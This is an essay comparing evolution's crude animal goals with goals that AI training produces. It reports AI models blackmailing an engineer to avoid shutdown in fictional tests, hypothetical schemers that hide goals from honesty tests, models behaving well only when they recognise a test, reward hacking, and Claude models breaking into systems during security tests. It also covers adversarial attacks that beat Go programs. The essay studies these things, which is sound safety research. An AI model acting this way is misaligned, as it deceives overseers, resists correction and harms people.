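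*The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) argues that no genome could make every adult want something as abstract as genetic fitness, whatever environment they grew up in. Evolution's failure to find one is therefore unsurprising. A comparable AI project would try to make a system safe by choosing only its architecture and a few general training settings, which nobody is trying to do.

If this is right, one major reason animals have crude targets does not apply to AI. A developer can reward an AI for an answer that only someone who understands the subject well would recognise as correct, and doesn't have to reward simple cues like sweetness.

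But genes may be able to reach learned concepts indirectly. Asterisk describes a theory by Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, that divides the brain into two systems. A mostly inborn steering system, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, produces reflexes and reward signals. A learning system, which includes the cortex, builds a picture of the world. Byrnes proposes that circuits called Thought Assessors connect the two by learning to predict what the steering system will do.

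Laughter is one of Byrnes's best-developed examples. An inborn circuit makes a baby laugh when it detects slight danger in an otherwise safe situation, such as being tickled. A Thought Assessor receives signals from many cells in the learning system and learns to predict the laughter. Connections that improve the prediction remain, and others weaken. As the child learns more abstract concepts, the assessor can respond to those too, so a joke can eventually make the child laugh even though no gene represents jokes.

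Songbirds offer some evidence that inborn rewards can depend on learned standards. A young bird remembers an older bird's song and practises copying it. As it practises, its dopamine neurons fire according to whether a note comes closer to the remembered song or further from it. The reward is for matching a sound that the bird's genes could not have specified.

According to *Asterisk*, neuroscience supports Byrnes's theory but is far from validating its details. If he is right, a crude inborn cue can lead to a sophisticated target, and evolution is less limited than Pope's plane suggests. That would be another reason not to infer an animal's goal from what triggers its behavior.

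Even with direct access to a network's concepts, gradient descent may not make the right one the network's goal. A network that understands both welfare and praise could learn to pursue either if both led to the same rewards.

Delay limits what can be rewarded in both evolution and AI training. A reward for reproduction itself would come too late to teach an animal much, and *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a similar problem for developers who want an AI to advance research over many years. They cannot measure the result in time, so they may have to reward whatever looks like progress. Even developers who can reward any concept in the network cannot reward the intended result if nobody can tell when the AI has achieved it.

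### Comparing training to dog breeding

Some critics of the evolution argument prefer to compare training with selective breeding. Squirrels evolved without anyone directing the process, but a breeder decides which dogs will have puppies and what conditions they will live in, much as a developer chooses the text, tasks and rewards for an AI.

The results of dog breeding are fairly encouraging. Dogs have lower levels of stress hormones than wolves and a strong hormonal response to human faces, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted. Judging dogs only by how much they want to spread their genes would be misleading, because breeders selected them for good behaviour around people.

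Developers also have an advantage over breeders. A breeder must wait for useful differences to arise by chance and can only choose between whole dogs, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly. Breeding is therefore a good comparison for choosing what to reward, while learning within a lifetime is a better one for how the changes happen. The human brain's inborn rewards are mostly fixed and can reinforce cruelty and cheating, but a developer can choose different rewards.

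Breeders select for traits they can see, and don't always consider the side effects. People who wanted bulldogs with flatter faces got dogs that struggle to breathe. Breeders also cannot see why a dog behaves well. A dog that loves its owner and a dog that has learned that gentle dogs get fed may behave identically at home. This is why *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares AI developers to natural selection: they push an AI towards the behaviour they want without knowing what inside the AI produces it.

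Dogs are also much less capable than their owners, who can restrain or retrain them. A far more intelligent dog that loved its owner might decide that it could find or create a better owner. Breeders selecting for friendliness have never had to produce a goal that would be safe in a dog that intelligent.

### Looking for failures and retraining

Developers can test an AI before they release it and train it again if it fails. Natural selection has no such step, so defences against cuckoos spread in a host species only after birds without them have lost broods. Hosts do evolve, however, and so do their parasites. For example, bronze-cuckoo chicks have come to resemble the chicks of their fairy-wren hosts.

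Pope argues that developers usually have no such opponent during training. Attackers will soon concentrate on the 1% of new attacks that a security measure fails to block, but gradient descent will not change to defeat a training method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time. Pope accepts that opponents appear after release, when users look for ways to make the AI misbehave. Users who succeed are exploiting the AI much as a cuckoo exploits a warbler. Pope also accepts that a badly misaligned AI could itself become an opponent.

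Testing works less well for rare failures. Suppose an AI fails in one conversation in a million. A hundred thousand randomly chosen tests would have about a 10% chance of finding the failure, and a 95% chance would require about three million. If people had 100 million conversations a day with the AI, it would fail about 100 times a day. Testers can do much better by looking for unusual situations, as Tinbergen did when he showed gull chicks artificial heads. But they have to think of the right kind of situation or use a program that can search for it.

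### A model of selection in training

The argument that training produces proxies doesn't depend on the comparison with evolution. A commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* points out that you can train a complex system to a low loss without learning how it gets there, so nobody can be confident how the system will behave in new conditions without studying it further.

The essay accepts the weak version of the evolution argument, that selection by some criterion can produce something whose goal differs from that criterion. It objects to drawing stronger conclusions from evolution now that researchers can study AI systems directly. Similarly, someone estimating the casualties of a particular war would give far more weight to evidence about that war than to the average for all wars.

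*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, published on the Alignment Forum in December 2025, describes in detail how selection could work within training. It treats an AI as a collection of "cognitive patterns", which are computations that influence what the AI does. For example, one pattern might make a robot reach for nearby rubbish. A pattern's influence is how much the AI's actions depend on it, and reward training increases the influence of patterns that lead to high scores. A "motivation" is a pattern that favours actions it predicts will lead to a particular result.

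To predict which motivations will gain influence, the model uses a diagram of causes and effects. The AI's actions affect its score, its score affects which patterns training strengthens, and those patterns then affect what the AI does after release. For each possible goal, a researcher asks whether pursuing it would cause the motivation behind it to survive this process. In the model's basic version, three kinds of motivation do as well as possible:

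- Fitness-seekers want reward, or influence over the AI's later behaviour, for its own sake. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as a natural hypothesis because reward is a simple goal that doesn't require unnecessary reasoning about means.
- Schemers want something that they can get by keeping their influence. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run might behave well in training so that developers release it.
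- Kludges are combinations of limited motives that together earn a high score, such as wanting to pass tests and wanting to please a scorer.

A kludge of motives is the most like an animal's several inborn urges. Each motive can be crude and needs to work in only some situations. The AI may also be able to act faster on a kludge than on a general goal, since it doesn't have to work out how each action would lead to reward.

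An AI system with a kludge of narrow motives does badly on a new kind of task if none of them fits, and training will then tend to strengthen more general motivations. A few narrow motives may be enough if developers use only a few kinds of reward, but a general goal has a greater advantage if they use thousands. Varied training should therefore make crude targets less likely, but the general goal that replaces them may be reward itself rather than what the developers intended.

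Mistakes in the rewards put systems with the intended goal at a disadvantage. Suppose that 2 of the 100 tests for a program are wrong. A system that writes correct code will pass 98, while one whose goal is to pass every test will pass all 100. The second system therefore has an advantage of about 2%, and the idealised equation for selection shows it taking over in 232 rounds.

Real training doesn't select this strongly. Many current models finish training without ever trying reward exploits that would have improved their scores, so the outcome also depends on what a model was already inclined to do. The post also considers a counting argument for schemers, based on the claim that far more long-term goals lead to scheming than to seeking reward. A commenter objects that such arguments aren't valid without evidence about what neural networks tend to learn.

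The model also covers "honest tests", in which developers credibly offer the AI a high reward for doing something harmful or unproductive. An AI that wants reward should accept and so reveal its goal, while one that wants to keep its influence should refuse. Repeated testing could therefore remove reward-seekers but leave schemers that are good at hiding their goals. Fairy-wrens may have done something similar by abandoning the least convincing cuckoo chicks.

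Developers may also train an AI on situations too much like their tests, so that it learns to behave well only when it recognises a test. According to the post, this seems to have happened to some extent with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a later post by the same author, explains why the differences between these motivations matter even if they produce the same behaviour in training. A very capable AI that wants reward might find new and dangerous ways to get it. An AI that exploits rewards only through a set of narrow motives is less likely to do so. So a crude target is not always the most dangerous kind, and a schemer's goal need not be crude.

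The later post also acknowledges that the model leaves out reflection, which might be the main source of an AI's motivations. Much of what people want comes from culture rather than from selection among their ancestors, and AIs may develop their own culture as they get better at remembering and communicating. The model is useful for working out what training rewards, but it cannot be used to establish which motivations a particular AI has.

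### Differences that affect how crude an AI's targets are

Natural selection and training can both produce proxies because both select behaviour by its results. Their differences matter more for how crude the proxies are likely to be than for whether proxies arise.

| Difference from natural selection | Effect on crude targets | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Training changes the network that acts, while selection changes genes that set up a learner | Less likely | The difference is clear, but it matters less for inborn animal responses, and learning within a lifetime also produces proxies |
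| Training can connect reward to any concept in the network, while genes must start from inborn cues | Less likely | The limit on genomes is well supported, but they may get around part of it if Byrnes is right |
| Developers choose the tasks and rewards | Less likely if they can judge the results well | Moderately; friendly dogs are encouraging, but bulldogs show that breeders can overlook harm |
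| Raters and tests can reward the wrong behaviour, while an animal cannot fake reproductive success | More likely | Well; flattery and faulty coding tests show how it happens |
| Developers can look for failures and retrain before release | Less likely when tests expose the failure, but hidden targets may survive | Well for common failures; the concern about hidden targets is mostly theoretical |
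| Developers can train one system on a very wide range of tasks | Less likely, though the system may come to want reward itself | Weakly; this is mainly a theoretical prediction |

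## What changes when a system learns concepts before goals

Natural selection gave people a taste for sugar long before anyone could understand nutrition. A language model learns in the opposite order. Pretraining on human writing first teaches it what people mean by honesty and harm, and developers then reward some of its answers over others.

The order in which a system learns concepts and goals may be the largest break in the analogy between animals and AI systems. Other differences, such as being able to retrain a system that fails a test, affect how well developers can aim training at a target, but this one affects which targets are available. Natural selection produced crude targets partly because genes could not specify better ones, whereas a pretrained network already contains many concepts that could serve as better targets.

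The difference matters only for systems that learn concepts in pretraining, before they learn goals. A program that learns a video game from reward alone starts without any concepts, so animals are a closer comparison for it.

### Attaching behaviour to an existing concept

Suppose some units in a network already respond when a speaker says something the speaker believes is false, which would help the network predict the rest of a novel in which someone is lying. Reward training could then make the network honest by adjusting only the connections between these units and the network's answers. If the network lacked these units, training would have to build them first, and a cruder rule, such as avoiding the phrase "trust me", might raise the reward sooner.

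*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives an early example. OpenAI trained a language model, InstructGPT, to follow instructions in English, and it also followed instructions in French. A response tied to particular English words would not have carried over to French, so the model had probably learned something more general about following instructions.

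But InstructGPT also gave competent answers to questions its developers did not want it to answer, such as how to commit crimes. This may be because training had attached its behaviour to the concept of doing what people ask, when the developers wanted something closer to doing what people ask unless it is harmful. If so, the system learned the wrong target even though that target was a concept rather than a surface cue.

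More direct evidence comes from inside the networks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the individual units of language models before and after further training, and found that it reused functions the units had learned in pretraining. This supports the optimistic argument about how training works. However, researchers had deliberately trained these models to have faults such as hidden bad behaviour, so training can evidently use existing concepts for bad targets as well as good ones.

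### Having a concept without caring about it

A con artist can understand honesty very well without valuing it. Ngo and colleagues argue that developers likewise cannot expect a capable system to adopt their intended goal just because it understands that goal. Gradient descent selects for a good score, with some bias towards simple solutions, regardless of what the developers intended.

"Be helpful" and "seem helpful" usually lead to the same answer. Suppose pretraining leaves a system with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of being helpful over seeming helpful. Ten thousand conversations in which both goals earn the same score leave those odds unchanged. But suppose that in 50 others, raters score the answer that only seems helpful 10% higher. If each conversation counts as one round in the idealised equation for selection, these 50 multiply the odds in favour of seeming helpful by 1.1⁵⁰, or about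 117, which brings them to about 29 to 1. If the raters had noticed the difference and scored real help 10% higher, the odds would have risen to about 470 to 1 in favour of being helpful.

In this example, pretraining makes both goals available and gives one of them a head start, but the result depends on a few conversations that distinguish them. Learning concepts before goals therefore helps developers a lot if they can judge those conversations correctly, but much less if they can't.

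Better understanding can even make the problem worse. Ngo and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers gave language models examples with false labels. Smaller models often ignored the false labels, but larger ones recognised the pattern and produced more falsehoods. Similarly, a system that understands its raters well can learn what they mistakenly believe, which a less capable system would miss.

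### Training on reasons instead of examples

In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published tests that put AI systems in fictional dilemmas. Systems from several developers sometimes did very harmful things, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Claude did this and which kinds of training would stop it.

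They concluded that the main cause was a gap in Claude 4's safety training. Nearly all of that training was ordinary chats in which the model had no tools, such as a program for sending email. The good behaviour it learned there did not fully carry over to tests in which it could act. The model then seems to have fallen back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in stories. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude.

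Adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to the training chats made test scores improve faster, even though no chat required a tool. This poses a difficulty for the optimistic argument, because Claude 4 surely had a concept of blackmail, yet its good behaviour depended partly on the format of the conversation.

Kutasov and colleagues then gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of further training. They measured how often it chose the harmful action, averaged over tests that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The amount of training text is in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

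| Further training | Tokens | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the tests, with answers that avoid the harmful action | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that also explain the ethical reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | 1% |

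In the advice conversations, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or getting around oversight, and the model gave careful advice. The model did not face the dilemma itself and could only talk. Training on these conversations worked as well as training on the largest set of dilemmas modelled on the tests, and it used about one twenty-eighth as much text. If training could attach good behaviour only to surface cues, the advice conversations should have helped much less than those dilemmas.

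The advice-trained model also did best overall on a broader automated audit covering many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests improved the test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Anthropic used such dilemmas to train a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training.

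The quality of the answers mattered more than the subject of the advice. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate of harmful choices was 19%, barely better than with no further training. The comparison between advice and near-copies of the tests therefore reflects differences in the answers as well as in how similar the situations were to the tests. Good explanations seem to account for much of the benefit.

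In another set of experiments, the researchers trained models on documents instead of conversations. The documents were generated articles about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, and none were written with the blackmail test in mind. Training on a large collection of them reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit lasted through later reward training, although that training pushed in the same direction by rewarding harmless behaviour.

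Models that remembered more facts about the constitution tended to do better on the blackmail test, which suggests that they did more than memorise the text. But they gave different answers to "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?", and this gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can evidently learn what Claude is supposed to value without fully treating those values as its own, which is very close to having a concept without caring about it.

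### When good behaviour does not carry over

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a similar experiment from March 2026 with a less encouraging result. The researchers trained one copy of a pretrained model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, a second copy on the same number of documents about AIs that behave badly, and a third on neither set. All three then received reward training on subjects such as mathematics and coding, with no safety training.

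On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies scored in the expected order. On most tests that used ordinary chats, it made little difference whether the documents had described good or bad AIs, except that the good examples helped on the blackmail test. On another chat test, which looked for concern about people's long-term well-being, the copy trained on bad examples did better. When the three copies had to carry out tasks, their average scores did not differ significantly.

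The two sets of documents taught the same concepts with opposite examples. OpenAI suggests that both may have made AI alignment more prominent to the model, which could explain why bad examples sometimes helped. If so, the documents supplied a concept but did little to determine how the model would use it.

Anthropic's documents worked better even though OpenAI used about 340 million tokens, more than ten times as many as Anthropic's main set of stories. The reason may be the content, since Anthropic's documents explained a particular character's values at length, while OpenAI's described many fictional AIs choosing between actions. It could also be the later training, which reinforced those values in Anthropic's case but didn't reward OpenAI's model for behaving like the good AIs.

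Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, is more pessimistic about alignment training in general. He wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), that it "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If so, alignment training often produces something more like a habit tied to a setting than a goal.

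Lindsey's statement and the advice experiment are compatible. Lindsey describes what often happens, whereas Kutasov and colleagues tried many sets of training data and highlighted the ones that worked best. They also used the blackmail test to guide these choices. Repeatedly choosing between methods by their scores on a test inflates the winning score, even if no model trains on the test. The separate audits are therefore stronger evidence than the fall from 22% to 1%.

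Other recent evidence is more favourable. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than methods that 28 experienced human researchers devised in up to eight hours each. Anthropic cautions that the audits are only proxies for real misbehaviour, and that nobody tested whether the improvements would survive extensive reward training on other tasks. In OpenAI's experiment, the documents' effects tended to fade after that kind of training.

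### Amodei's case that models have many motives

If pretraining supplies many concepts, it may also supply many motives. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues for this in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (covered in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). Amodei objects to the argument that powerful AI will inevitably seek power because power helps with almost any goal. He thinks this argument wrongly assumes that a model has one narrow goal and calculates how best to reach it.

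In his account, a model learns a wide range of humanlike motives and personas from human writing, and later training mostly selects among these rather than giving the model a new goal from scratch. He bases this on Anthropic's research into personas and into how models report on their own internal states. He also argues that nobody can reliably predict from first principles how a system trained in millions of situations will behave. He still thinks models could become dangerous, but in less tidy ways.

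Some results from Kutasov and colleagues support him. A model that behaves differently when the AI in a story has another name, or improves after reading stories about kind AIs, looks more like an actor with several possible roles than a machine with one fixed goal. But its behaviour could still come from a set of habits, and having many roles does not mean any of them has rich goals.

A system with many motives can still behave narrowly in a particular task. Reed warblers have many urges, yet they spend weeks feeding a cuckoo chick. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. The models were running without their usual safeguards, and a mistake in the set-up had given them internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents, and a similar one at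 the UK AI Security Institute, partly to "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task".

Ngo and colleagues raise a further problem with relying on a mixture of good and bad goals. Suppose a system wants both to be honest and to make as much money as possible, but its concept of honesty differs slightly from ours. If it can think of only ten ways to make money, it may judge the honesty of each as we would, but if it can think of a million, it will probably consider some honest that we would not. A small error in a good goal can therefore matter more as the system becomes more capable.

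Some critics reply to Amodei that power is useful regardless of a model's psychology. More money, computers and influence would help with many projects, so a system that searches hard enough for ways to succeed will find plans that involve gaining them. Defenders of his position answer that a system can find such a plan without being motivated to follow it. A programming system might understand that taking over a data centre would help it finish some software, yet just write the software because training shaped it to do that.

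The disagreement is partly about which systems people will build. Current models may work mostly from trained habits, but systems that search more widely for ways to get results may still outcompete them. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones.

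### Could competition remove narrow goals?

Even if training gave a system a narrow goal, the goal might not last. According to one argument, which draws on the philosopher Nick Land, a superintelligent machine devoted to paperclips is possible, but competition would not favour it. As the machine learned more physics and redesigned itself, it would have to keep working out what counts as a paperclip. A rival that valued intelligence and new abilities for their own sake would not have this extra work. Over time, the surviving systems would want to become more capable, because being more capable helps in almost any situation.

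If the argument is right, these systems would have open-ended goals, which would count against the claim that goals stay crude as capability grows. They would not necessarily be kind to people.

How strongly competition selects against a narrow goal depends on how much the goal holds a system back. If a goal of making paperclips left a machine 1% further behind its rival in each round of competition, the machine would have less than 1% of the rival's resources after 500 rounds. If the disadvantage were 0.001% a round, it would still have 99.5%. The smaller disadvantage seems at least as plausible, because the machine could spend nearly all its time improving itself and make the paperclips later. It would then behave almost exactly like its rival, which would leave competition little basis for favouring either one.

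A machine with a narrow goal might also win early and end the competition. Supporters of the argument reply that it would still have to repair itself, watch for new threats and control its successors, and that intelligence would help with all of these. This gives the machine a reason to stay intelligent, but no reason to give up a narrow goal such as making paperclips.

Humans are the main counterexample. Urges that evolved for finding food and winning status now lead people to map the early universe and devote their lives to chess. This is good evidence that a capable mind can extend an old urge to new things. But people who study the universe still like sugar. Their goals have broadened mainly by adding new ones while keeping the old proxies.

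### Could a system reason its way to a different goal?

A system might also revise its goals by thinking about them. During a long task, an agent has to check whether each step serves the larger purpose and drop the steps that don't. An agent that is good at this could check the user's request in the same way, and then its own reasons for following requests. Its deepest goals are implicit in its parameters, and its developers never wrote them down in one place, so it might be wrong about them and later change its mind.

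Such reasoning could also lead the agent to apply its values to cases its developers never covered in training, for example if it tested a principle by imagining that it ran a company or a country. If it had a lasting memory, it could keep its conclusions. It might even protect them from later changes, since an agent with several goals has a reason to settle which ones matter most.

One objection is that thinking about a drive does not remove it. People who understand why they get thirsty still get thirsty. Developers also train language models heavily to follow instructions, and a model may be unable to reason its way out of that training, just as a person can't reason their way out of thirst. Hunger strikers are a partial counterexample. They remain hungry, but a goal they adopted through reasoning overrides the hunger, sometimes until they die.

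Reasoning also has to start from something the agent already values. A hunger striker gives up food for a cause that matters more to her. A system that cared only about paperclips would have no such cause, and thinking carefully about its goal might only give it a more exact definition of a paperclip. A system with many motives has more values to reason from, so reflection seems more likely to broaden goals that are already fairly broad. Reflection could also make good goals worse if, for example, a model that behaves kindly out of trained habit concluded that kindness was never its real aim.

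Researchers could test this by training a language model to pursue a narrow target, then giving it long tasks and a memory. They would prompt one copy to reason about what its work was for and have another work without that prompt. Later, both copies would have to choose between the narrow target and something the first copy had rated above it. Choosing the alternative would have to mean doing meaningfully worse on the target, because a model that had only learned to talk about broader values would still choose the target.

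## Narrow targets and exaggerated stimuli in tested AI systems

Researchers can train a hundred small neural networks in different ways and compare what they pursue, which nobody can do with reed warblers. They can also search for the input that a network responds to most strongly. They have tested systems ranging from agents in simple video games to large language models, and the results are mixed.

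### Agents that pursued the wrong target

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a computer-generated level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns a reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that a trained system stays competent in new conditions but pursues a target other than the intended one.

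An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it often. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in which the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.5%. The difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at staying alive. Another training method produced an agent that went back for the coin, although it received no information about rewards in the new levels.

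Small changes to training also helped. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, agents pursued it much more reliably. Without those levels, the coin was always at the end, so agents could learn the crude target of reaching the end instead.

This looks like a narrow goal, though a routine of running right and jumping over obstacles would look much the same. Langosco and colleagues also mention that an agent might fail to recognise a coin in an unfamiliar place, in which case it would be a crude coin detector.

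Their maze experiment is better evidence of a goal, because the route to a target in a maze often leads away from it at first. They trained an agent in computer-generated mazes where a piece of cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent still found its way to the upper right corner. A fixed sequence of movements could not reach that corner in one new maze after another.

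To separate goals from routines more formally, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path. An agent that earns little reward in new conditions has misgeneralised its goal if, on average,

P(path, if the agent is pursuing some goal) > P(path, if it is following a rule without a goal)

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a definition of goal misgeneralization that also covers systems trained without rewards. The system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new conditions, but its behaviour must fit some other goal instead. The definition explicitly does not require the system to represent that goal internally or desire it.

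In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent collected keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening the chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. The agent had come to treat keys as a target, though they were useful only as a means, much as an animal comes to value a landmark on the way to food.

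The agents may not have had a single goal, however. Each had one part that chose moves and another that estimated future reward. In CoinRun the two parts learned different proxies, so an observer would infer a different goal from each.

Shah and colleagues tested an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following a partner that knew the order. When they gave it a partner that always went in a wrong order, the agent kept following, even though it could observe its reward falling. This resembles an outcome devaluation test, since the agent had evidence that its actions now brought a bad result. But its partner had always been right in training, so the agent had never needed to learn when to stop following. It may have had a narrow goal, such as staying with its partner, or only a habit. In either case, anyone who controlled the partner could exploit the agent.

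### Beating Go programs with weak play

KataGo was the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go when Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). They trained opponents that played only against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query its network to predict its moves. Training an opponent took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

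The first opponent tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not look ahead. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing early and trained a second opponent, which lured it into letting a large ring of its own stones be captured. The second opponent's success depended on how many positions KataGo searched before each move:

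| Positions KataGo searched per move | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% (1,048 games) |
| 4,096 | 95.7% |
| 10 million | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. The opponents that beat it lost to human amateurs, so they did not win by playing Go well. The win at 10 million positions was against a version of KataGo without the added rule on passing, so the table's comparison is not perfectly controlled.

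The ring attack shows that a program can have sophisticated means of winning and still detect threats crudely. KataGo kept playing as an agent that wanted to win would, but it apparently did not detect that its ring of stones was in danger. Winning at Go is a narrow goal, but it is the one KataGo's makers intended. Searching further ahead did not fully protect the program, presumably because the search uses the same network to judge the positions it reaches.

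KataGo's developer later added positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained opponent, using a bigger, oblong ring, still won 56% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. The original attack won more often against an undefended KataGo, so the training seems to have reduced the weakness without removing it. Cuckoos have similarly evolved ways around their hosts' defences.

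### How early training shapes later targets

The CoinRun agents learned one task, but developers train modern systems in several stages. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied what remains of an earlier target after a system has learned a later one.

Brown and Young's agents were networks with 4.8 million parameters that moved through small mazes. Each maze contained an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Reaching the object earned a reward of 1, and each step that did not reach it brought a penalty of 0.1. Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one object each, then trained copies of them on a second object, which produced 96 more agents. For part of the study they added 190 agents, many of which had also encountered an object that earned nothing.

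They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They used 24 kinds of object, some with colours or shapes that no agent had been trained to pursue. This gave 276 pairs, and they tested each agent on each pair 100 times.

Nothing in training required the agents to choose consistently between unfamiliar objects, but they largely did. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, so that

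P(agent chooses A over B) = 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two objects have the same score, the agent has a probability of one half of favouring either one. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would favour in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

Shape usually mattered more than colour, though this depended on the shape. An agent that had learned to reach red crosses strongly preferred crosses to other red objects, while one that had learned to reach red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Black had the least influence of any colour, probably because the maze walls were black.

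Preferences from early training persisted. An agent that learned to reach blue diamonds and then red crosses still had strong preferences for blue things and for diamonds. When the two targets shared a feature, the second stage of training strengthened the preference for that feature and produced only a weak preference for the new one. For example, an agent that learned to reach red diamonds and then red crosses had a much weaker preference for crosses than one that had learned only red crosses.

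Brown and Young explain these results with a model in which training raises the values of a target's features until their total reaches a fixed level. A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose the level is 2, all features start at 0, and training raises both of a target's features equally:

| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 0 | 1 |
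| Red diamond | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the third row, a red cross is already worth 1 when the second stage begins, because it is red. Training then adds only another 1, split equally between red and cross, and the value of diamonds stays the same. Given a blue diamond and a blue cross, this agent would choose the diamond about 62% of the time, although its latest training rewarded only crosses.

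Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". If a rat has already learned that food follows a light, it learns little about a tone that the experimenter then adds to the light. Brown and Young note that their model closely resembles a standard 1972 model of such conditioning.

The full model, which lets some features gain value faster than others, uses 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. It predicted the preferred object in about 88% of clear cases. A version given only the last stage of training was right in 77%, so the earlier stage mattered. A version given both stages but not their order was right in 87%, so order had a real but small effect overall.

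These agents flexibly pursue crude targets, which is good evidence that skilled behaviour can serve a target defined by one or two features. It is harder to tell whether an agent has the wrong goal or is misidentifying the object. An agent that learned to reach red crosses and then heads for a blue one may be after any cross, or it may be mistaking the blue cross for a red one. If colour never mattered in its training, there may be no fact about which is true, as in the old puzzle about whether a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things is after flies or anything that fits that description.

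The study is also limited evidence about larger systems. Brown and Young used one kind of network and one kind of task, and trained each agent only once. The networks began with random parameters and learned only from mazes, so they had none of the concepts that a language model acquires in pretraining.

### Text and images that models strongly prefer

The closest parallel to Tinbergen's painted heads is a set of experiments on language models. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), Richard Ren and colleagues made models choose between pairs of options, then searched for text and images that the models would choose over other options. Gioino (2026) reports in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* that the study covered 56 models and that Ren described the procedure as optimising just one thing, "what do you prefer, A or B".

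To turn choices into scores, Ren and colleagues gave each option an average value μ and a spread σ, which measures how much the model's valuation varies. In the usual form of this method, the chance of choosing A over B is

P = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

where Φ converts the difference into a probability. If A has an average value of 2, B has 1 and both have a spread of 1, the model should choose A about 76% of the time.

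The Center for AI Safety used reinforcement learning to write passages that a model would choose in hypothetical comparisons. The winning passage for Alibaba's language model Qwen 2.5 72B lists sunlight through leaves, children's laughter, freshly baked bread, soft grass, a loved one's hand, smiling friends and a cup of tea. In contrived comparisons, models chose such passages over saving a human life. The Center also reports that models preferred a description of a cosy afternoon to curing cancer.

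This passage is much like the large, densely speckled green egg that herring gulls preferred to their own. Each item on the list is ordinary and pleasant, but the passage combines far more of them than most descriptions do.

The researchers made the images by starting from random noise and using gradient ascent, as in feature visualisation, to raise the model's preference score. *AI "Euphorics" Experiments* (2026), a guide to the study, gives figures for the vision-language model Qwen 2.5 VL 72B. The score began at about −2, passed that of the best natural image after about 75 steps, and settled near +4.5 by step 500. When the model ranked 30 images alongside 644 written descriptions, it placed the optimised images above 97 to 100% of the descriptions, including "cancer is cured".

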